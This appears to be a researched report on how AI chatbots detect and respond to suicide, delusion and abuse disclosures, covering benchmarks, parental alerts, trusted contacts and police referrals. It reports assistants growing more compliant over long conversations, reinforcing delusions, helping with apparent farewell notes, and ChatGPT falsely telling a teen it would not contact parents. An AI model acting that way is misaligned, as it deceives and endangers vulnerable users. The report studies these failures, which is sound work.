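| Continuing a real conversation that an older Claude model had begun | 36% | 73% | 70% |

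The models perform almost identically on single messages, but over a conversation the newer ones do much better than Opus 4.1, though they still fail often. The last test is the hardest because the older model's earlier replies may have been unhelpful, and language models tend to continue in the style of what came before. OpenAI uses a similar method, filling the earlier turns of very long test conversations with past models' mistakes.

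One reason for the decline may be that an assistant's own agreeable replies become part of the text it continues, so each concession makes the next more likely. Early warnings may also have less influence on its replies when thousands of words separate them from the latest request. And if a conversation darkens gradually, no single message stands out as the point where the assistant should respond differently.

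The same pattern appeared in *MINDEVAL* (2025), a benchmark from the digital health company Sword Health. One model played a patient with a detailed history, the model under test played a clinician, and a third scored the conversation. All 12 models averaged below 4 out of 6, and they scored lower in longer conversations and with patients who had more severe symptoms. Larger models and reasoning models were not reliably better. Assistants were tested as therapists, a higher standard than most developers claim to meet, but many users treat them as therapists.

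Starting a fresh conversation removes the accumulated text, but also the context a careful listener would need. A developer could instead have a separate model periodically reread the whole conversation, since it would have no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with.

### Independent tests of crisis replies

In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk of answering each question, from very low to very high, and the researchers asked each chatbot every question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and no chatbot directly answered a very-high-risk one. Between those extremes, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the levels of risk. Gemini was much less likely than the others to answer directly.

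The study tested models from 2024, so its results are out of date, but its practice of repeating questions is worth copying. A chatbot that answers safely 95 times in 100 would probably pass a test that asked only once. The study recorded only whether a chatbot answered directly, not whether the reply would have helped.

In a 2023 study in *JAMA Network Open*, John Ayers and colleagues asked ChatGPT 23 questions about addiction, violence, and mental and physical health. They judged 21 of the answers to be based on evidence, but only five named a specific source of help, so most would have left a person to find help on their own.

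Ryan Brewster and colleagues (2025), also in *JAMA Network Open*, tested 25 consumer chatbots while posing as teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, had been sexually assaulted or had a drug problem. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately in about 83% of conversations, and companion chatbots in about 22%. The assistants referred the teenager to help in 73% of cases, compared with 11% for the companion chatbots. The study included too few conversations with each chatbot to rank individual products, but the gap between the two groups is too large to dismiss.

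Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the most extensive test so far on 31 August 2026. The lab simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The users showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored the models on 14 behaviours that the lab had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

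Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected people with human support more often than older ones. The recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and occasionally with farewell notes. The man who wants help with a letter to his daughter is asking for this kind of help.

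Transluce also compared the models that developers rent to other companies with the chatbots that consumers use. Apart from showing banners that list sources of help, the consumer versions were not generally safer. The safeguards left out of OpenAI's published scores may therefore not prevent many bad replies. However, a test of separate conversations may underestimate the effect of a safeguard that needs weeks of history.

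OpenAI and Anthropic gave the lab anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots, and Google DeepMind also gave it special access. This made the simulations more realistic but left the lab partly dependent on the companies it was judging. The lab published its transcripts and a template of the legal agreements, so outsiders can check much of the work.

Most tests use too few conversations to rule out rare failures. If a model passes all 300 prompts in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. That would be a serious problem in a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

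### Noticing danger and answering well

A system can recognise danger and still respond badly. If a woman writes that she can't go on, and the assistant replies with a telephone number and an apology that it can't discuss the subject, it has detected the risk correctly, but she may feel rejected even by a machine. An assistant that misses the danger may still respond helpfully, asking how she has been sleeping and whether anyone is with her, simply because its replies are generally considerate.

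Most safety scores combine the two or, like CAREBench, count a refusal as safe, so Anthropic also measures how often its models refuse harmless requests that touch on suicide, such as a student's question about prevention. Claude Opus 4.5 refused fewer than one in a thousand of these requests.

School safeguarding practice suggests that a good reply asks an open question, calmly acknowledges what the person said, is honest about what the assistant can do, and offers a route to someone who can help. When suicide is a concern, clinicians also advise asking directly whether the person is thinking of killing themselves. Research has not found that asking gives people the idea. ChatGPT's teen mode seldom asked a question in reply to the Youth AI Safety Institute's crisis prompts, which is a weakness even when the reply included a referral.

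OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. It covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else, because most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies. The October card for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes the benchmark alongside the simulated conversations. Conversations about everyday problems matter for safeguarding because a person who gets a thoughtful answer about an argument with his wife may later mention something more serious.

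Automated grading is less reliable for judging the quality of a reply than for detecting a clear breach of policy. In *CounselBench*, a study with 100 mental health professionals, models acting as judges overrated answers and missed safety concerns that the professionals identified. The answers came from older models, but nearly every large test now relies on automated judges. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) uses judges from several developers, which reduces the chance that a model favours answers like its own but doesn't help with faults that all the judges miss.

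Developers could test recognition and response separately on the same conversations. They would record whether the system flagged the danger, then have clinicians rate the reply without knowing whether it had done so. Including many harmless conversations would also let them measure the false-positive rate. They could then tell whether to improve the detector or the replies.

### Testing for delusion and abuse

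Delusion has received much more attention since 2025. OpenAI, Transluce and *DelusionEval* all test how models respond to it, but these tests reveal little about how many people a detector would wrongly flag. That number could be large, because many healthy people hold unusual religious beliefs or private theories of physics, and someone who says a former partner is following her may be right.

Replies about suicide are in one respect easier to test than replies to delusions, because experts largely agree that a reply to someone in immediate danger should lead to urgent help. When a user expresses a delusion, the assistant should neither confirm the belief nor start an argument about it, and the right balance depends on how firmly the person holds it. If the assistant is too blunt, the person may switch to a chatbot that agrees with them.

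Tests of how assistants respond to disclosures of abuse are far less developed. In 2016 Adam Miner and colleagues tested scripted phone assistants, including Siri and Cortana, with direct statements about suicide, rape and domestic violence. Some recognised suicidal intent, but none recognised the statement "I am being abused". Modern models would easily understand that sentence. Possible abuse is harder to recognise when a child asks whether adults may have secrets with children, or when an adult with a learning disability mentions that his sister looks after all his money.

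Recent tests cover only parts of how assistants recognise and respond to distress and disclosure. Brewster and colleagues included a sexual assault scenario, and KIDBench included some questions in which a relative might be causing harm. OpenAI's simulated conversations cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but not disclosures of abuse by someone else. Transluce's invented users were in mental health crises.

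A good reply to suspected abuse differs from a good reply to suicidal thoughts. Asking directly about suicide is sound practice, but suggesting to a child that her stepfather hit her could distort her account. Advice to talk to family may protect a suicidal teenager but endanger an abused one. A model trained mainly on suicide cases could therefore learn to respond badly to abuse.

To test AI assistants, social workers and helpline counsellors could write several hundred partial disclosures and mix them with innocent remarks about sore arms, strict parents and family money. Developers would then learn how many disclosures their systems miss, how many ordinary families they would wrongly flag, and whether the assistant's next question lets the child answer in her own words.

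## Passing a concern to a helpline, a parent or the authorities

An assistant can't sit with a distressed person, take them to a doctor or check that they got home, so the last protection is to involve a person who can. Giving the user a helpline number lets them decide whether to contact someone, while alerting a parent or calling the police takes that decision away from them.

| Route | Usual trigger | Who checks first | What the recipient learns | Speed |
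|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline number on screen | Signs of risk in the conversation | Nobody | Nothing, unless the user makes contact | Seconds |
| Direct connection to a crisis line | The user accepts an offer to call or text | Nobody | Whatever the user tells the counsellor | Seconds, plus any queue |
| Alert to a linked parent (ChatGPT) | Serious self-harm, disordered eating, or a ban for violence | Trained staff, at least for the first two | The type of concern | Target of one hour |
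| Alert to a school | Worrying text on a school account or device | The software company's reviewers, or nobody | Often the pupil's own words | Minutes, or the next school day |
| Contact an adult has chosen (ChatGPT) | A serious concern about self-harm | Trained staff | That self-harm came up | Target of under an hour |
| Police (OpenAI) | An imminent, credible threat to someone else | Trained staff, then investigators | In one case, two months of messages | No published target |

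### Whether people use a helpline number

An assistant can show a helpline number to users of any age, without needing a linked account or disclosing anything about them to anyone else. The helpline has to serve the user's country and be open when they need it, so Anthropic's banner draws on ThroughLine, a company that maintains a list of helplines in more than 170 countries.

Many people who see a helpline number don't call it. Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock (2019) ran a randomised trial on Koko, a peer-support app, with users whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis. Only 22% said they were very likely to use the crisis services offered. Common reasons for reluctance were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. One group also received a short automated exchange about such obstacles and reported using crisis services 23% more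 often. Fewer than half of participants answered the follow-up, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the trial suggests that an assistant should ask what is stopping the person from calling.

An assistant can also offer to open the call or text conversation for the person, which is one of the two responses Adam's Law will require when a minor is in immediate danger. This saves them from copying a number, though they still have to tell their story again. In describing its safeguards, OpenAI explains when helplines appear, but not how many users then contact one.

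Researchers know more about what happens once someone calls. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2007) studied 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis centres and found that their hopelessness, psychological pain and intent to die fell during the call. Hopelessness and pain fell further over the following weeks among those the researchers could reach. People tend to call at their worst moments, so some would have improved anyway.

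In a 2013 trial, Gould's group randomised the order in which 17 centres received a suicide-intervention course. Callers who reached a counsellor with the training seemed less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful by the end of the call than those who reached one without it. This is good evidence that the counsellor's skill matters, but the trial didn't compare calling with not calling. Adam Hoffberg and colleagues (2020) reviewed 33 studies of crisis lines and found mostly favourable short-term results, but the studies had a high risk of bias.

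These studies predate 988, the short number that the United States introduced in July 2022 for its national suicide and crisis line. The new number makes the line easier to remember and reach, but the older results may not apply to everyone who now calls. In July 2025 the federal government ended 988's dedicated option for LGBTQ young people, some of whom can't safely talk to their families.

### How ChatGPT alerts a parent

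Parental alerts in ChatGPT began in September 2025 and work only between linked parent and teen accounts. Software flags something the teen has written, and trained reviewers then read it. If they see a serious concern, the parent gets an email, text message or push notification that describes the type of danger and suggests sources of support. The alert contains none of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't supply a transcript.

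The alerts originally covered self-harm. In July 2026 OpenAI added alerts for bans over violent activity, and in August it added alerts for disordered eating, but only in ordinary chats, not in its work and coding tools. In *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the post that launched the feature, OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, and said it preferred that to staying silent.

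None of the published triggers for an alert covers a child's disclosure that someone else is hurting her, such as the girl with the sore arm telling ChatGPT that her stepfather had hit her. This gap may be fortunate if her stepfather holds the linked account, but OpenAI's help page doesn't describe any other adult who would be told.

OpenAI's head of youth and families said that full-time employees review all flagged content and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Outside tests show how far it has been from that target:

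- **November 2025.** Common Sense Media waited between 24 hours and more than 48 hours for alerts after explicit messages about suicide and self-harm. Some never came.
- **July and August 2026.** The Youth AI Safety Institute sent 990 prompts from one linked account, of which psychiatrists had judged that 541 warranted a crisis resource. It received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after.
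- **August and September 2026.** On another account, with 251 such prompts among 450, it again received two alerts. Both arrived within an hour of testing on the subject.

The two latest alerts were faster, but two are too few to establish a typical speed. OpenAI sent four alerts for 792 serious prompts, but a parent needs only one warning about a crisis, so the other 788 weren't necessarily missed. The more troubling results are that new accounts produced no alerts and that OpenAI didn't repeat an alert when the dangerous conversations continued. The alerts also omitted the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether it had happened that evening or earlier in the week.

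Faster alerts are possible, at least on a small scale. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes tests of five AI therapy apps and rates one of them an unacceptable risk. But the Youth AI Safety Institute reports that when it evaluated apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A call is also harder to overlook than an email.

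When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky noted that OpenAI had not published how long parental alerts took or how often the system missed a case. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate the system's sensitivity or predictive value. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page already lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, so publishing a similar count of parental alerts should not be difficult.

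Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, wants to know how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many reviewers it has and how long they spend on each chat. He doubts it has hired enough reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* similarly describes a tiny group that can't keep up with millions of messages.

ChatGPT can also misinform teens about the alerts. In one of the Institute's tests, it told a 16-year-old's linked account that it was non-judgemental and wouldn't contact parents, even though notifications were on. A teacher who told a pupil the same thing and then phoned home would break a basic rule of safeguarding.

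Other developers have done less with alerts about conversations. When Google opened Gemini to under-13s, it promised to notify parents the first time their child used it, but that notice doesn't warn them of danger. In February 2026 Meta announced alerts for parents who supervise a teen's Instagram account when the teen repeatedly searches for terms about suicide or self-harm. It said it was working on similar alerts for conversations with its AI. For its adult users, Anthropic relies on the model's replies and the helpline banner.

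### What schools have learned from monitoring pupils

For years, American schools have used software to look for signs of danger in pupils' writing. Products such as Gaggle and GoGuardian Beacon scan documents, emails, searches or chats on school accounts and devices. Gaggle's software flags a passage, the company's reviewers decide whether it is serious, and the company alerts the school by email or, in urgent cases, by telephone. If nobody at the school answers, the company may call the police.

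Not every company includes human review. Researchers at the University of California San Diego (2025) examined the websites of 14 such companies and found that 86% advertised round-the-clock monitoring and 71% advertised automated flagging with AI, but only 43% mentioned human review.

The Associated Press obtained one of the few measured false-alarm rates through a public records request. In ten months, Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 about ordinary homework, even though Gaggle normally reviews flags before passing them on.

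Gaggle claims to have saved thousands of lives. Counting a life as saved means assuming that the pupil would otherwise have died, but most people who write about suicide do not die by it. There is little independent research. Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at RAND (2023) interviewed school staff who described pupils in danger whom nobody would otherwise have noticed, but they found little evidence on how accurate the software was or whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Researchers could test the software properly by introducing it in some districts before others and comparing hospital visits and deaths.

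The harms are also known mainly from reporting and surveys:

- **Police and hospitals.** In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases, the Associated Press found. Some may have been rescues and others frightening mistakes, and the count doesn't separate them. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke in a school chat, and she spent the night in custody.
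- **Outing.** In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, 29% of LGBTQ pupils said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. One case known to many classmates could raise that figure considerably.
- **Leaks.** A school district in Washington state accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents that its software had collected, including writing about depression and sexuality.

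AI assistants could repeat each of these problems, and users tell them more than pupils reveal in a school essay. But school staff, unlike a chatbot company, know the pupil and can follow up in person the next day.

### The dispute over telling parents

Jason Jones and colleagues (2019) questioned more than 5,000 adolescents aged 11 to 17 and a parent of each, and found that half the parents of those who had thought about suicide didn't know. A parent who finds out can stay with the child, make the home safer and arrange treatment. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who studies eating disorders, told Engadget that she supports alerting parents because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on parents to help restore their child's weight. She acknowledged that some parents contribute to the problem.

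One of the Youth AI Safety Institute's test cases shows the danger of alerting a parent. Testers posed as a suicidal 14-year-old girl with a dead mother and an abusive father, and one message warned that the father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. ChatGPT sent no alert, which the Institute counted as a failure. On a real account, though, the only parent who could receive an alert would probably have been that father. An alert might still save her life, but someone would first need to work out who she could safely go home to.

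Alerts can also reveal a teen's sexuality. OpenAI doesn't send parents the conversation, but a parent who learns that a son has discussed suicide will probably ask him why, and he may not be able to answer without coming out. That can have serious consequences if his family rejects him. Caitlin Ryan and colleagues (2009) surveyed 224 lesbian, gay and bisexual young adults, and those who recalled strong family rejection were more than eight times as likely to report a suicide attempt as those who recalled little or none. The study relied on participants' memories and can't prove that rejection caused the attempts.

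Teens who expect an alert may also say less. Carol Ford and colleagues (1997) tested this with doctors by playing 562 Californian high-school students a recording of a medical visit. The doctor promised complete confidentiality to some students, promised it with exceptions to others, and didn't mention it to the rest. The students then said whether they would return to that doctor.

| What the doctor said | Would return |
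|---|---|
| Nothing about confidentiality | 53% |
| Confidential, with exceptions | 62% |
| Completely confidential | 72% |

Explaining the exceptions to confidentiality scored ten points lower than promising absolute confidentiality, but higher than not mentioning confidentiality at all. Since no responsible adult could keep an absolute promise, explaining the exceptions is the approach to copy. An assistant could explain before a crisis that conversations are mostly private but that a parent may hear about a serious danger.

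Compulsory notification may have a larger effect. Diane Reddy and colleagues (2002) asked 950 girls under 18 at family-planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents they wanted prescription contraceptives. Fifty-nine per cent said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment for infections.

Both studies recorded what teenagers said they would do, and findings about doctors may not apply to chatbots. A girl deterred from a clinic has few alternatives, but a teen who dislikes ChatGPT's alerts can quickly unlink the account or switch to another assistant. OpenAI could check whether the alerts deter teens by comparing what they discuss before and after they link their accounts. Golin argues that the company should have tried the alerts with a smaller group first, to learn whether they flagged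 the right teenagers and led to better outcomes for them.

### Other people who could receive the alert

When setting up the account, a teen could name an adult other than a parent, such as an aunt, an older sister or a school counsellor. The teen would then have less reason to hide a crisis, and a counsellor would know what to do. But a teen might choose someone who would keep the secret, and an adult who was exploiting the teen might offer to be the contact. If parents had to approve the choice, an abusive parent could refuse. Counsellors and other professionals whose jobs the company could verify seem the safest options, although they may be asleep when the alert arrives.

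The company could also connect the teen to a trained person before telling anyone at home. That person could ask whether it is safe to involve a parent, while a reviewer reading a transcript can only guess. Crisis lines already work this way. In a 2016 study of 491 calls from people at imminent risk of suicide, Gould and colleagues found that counsellors got the caller to help with a safety plan in about three-quarters of cases and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. An assistant's users haven't chosen to call anyone, so fewer might cooperate, but even a lower success rate would avoid many unwanted alerts.

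Adam's Law allows withholding the alert when a parent seems dangerous. The concern then needs to go to someone else, because otherwise the teens with the most dangerous homes get the least help.

### Contacts that adults choose

Adults have a stronger claim than children to decide who learns about their troubles. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched an app called Samaritans Radar, which scanned the tweets of people its users followed and alerted the users to signs of distress. Those people had not agreed to this and usually didn't know. Critics pointed out that a stalker could use the app to learn when someone was vulnerable, and Samaritans suspended it after nine days.

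OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an opt-in feature that lets an adult nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to start the conversation. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message, which gives the general reason and a link to expert advice but no chat details. OpenAI tries to complete the review in under an hour.

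The warning gives users a chance to reach out themselves, and OpenAI's description of its alerts to parents doesn't mention a similar one. A warning may also make some people stop typing or remove the contact, which they can do at any time. Most adults have a right to do so, but the case is harder when illness has changed someone's judgement. During a manic episode, a person can easily remove the contact, just as they can undo a time limit they set themselves. An optional delay of a few days before removal might help, much like the instructions some people with bipolar disorder write in advance about how they want to be treated in a crisis.

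Trusted Contact also covers only self-harm. It would not alert anyone that a widower was sending his savings to a stranger, or that a user had developed a delusion. The most isolated people may have nobody to nominate, and a woman with a controlling husband may have to nominate him. Someone with a learning disability could choose a contact with a support worker's help, provided they understood what the contact might learn about them.

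### Emergency services

OpenAI treats danger to the user and danger to others differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The next month it said it was working out when to involve emergency services for a teen, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

AI companies can report threats against others to the police. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations and trained staff assess them in context. Staff pass the most serious cases on for deeper investigation using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk.

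In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It did not tell the police, because reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police after the ban but before the shooting. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to the Canadian government that a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that the company would have referred the account under the new rules. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm that has sued OpenAI, cites reports that some staff had wanted to call the police. It also quotes OpenAI's concern that officers who arrive unannounced can distress a young person.

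OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show how many threats were real or what the police did. According to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the company plans regular reports from early 2027.

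OpenAI probably protected a woman by reporting her former boyfriend, a 25-year-old man in Florida, to the FBI after he told ChatGPT in detail how he would kill her. In May 2026 federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies, and officers checked on the woman, who had also saved many threatening messages. He later pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation (IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today story). His conversations about the break-up had begun in March, which suggests that referral is not always quick.

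Calling emergency services about a suicidal person usually leads to a welfare check, in which police officers visit to see whether the person is safe. Facebook has used this route since 2017. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2018 that its detection system had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. The company did not publish what happened to those people, so nobody can say how many visits saved a life, found nothing wrong or made matters worse.

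Police visits sometimes go badly. The Washington Post identified 178 cases between 2019 and 2021 in which American police shot and killed people they had been called to help. The risk of any one visit is surely small, but it can't be calculated because the total number of such calls is unknown. Lesser harms are more common and harder to count. The New York Times reported in 2024 that police had woken a teenager in Missouri because school software had flagged a poem she had written long before.

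Some cities send health workers instead of police to certain emergency calls. Denver's STAR programme sends a mental health clinician and a paramedic, and Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne (2022) found that reports of minor offences fell by 34% in the areas it served, with no sign of a rise in violent crime. They did not measure suicides. An AI company can't arrange this kind of response for a user in another city. It can pass on an address and what the person wrote, but the local emergency service decides whether to send a clinician or an armed officer.
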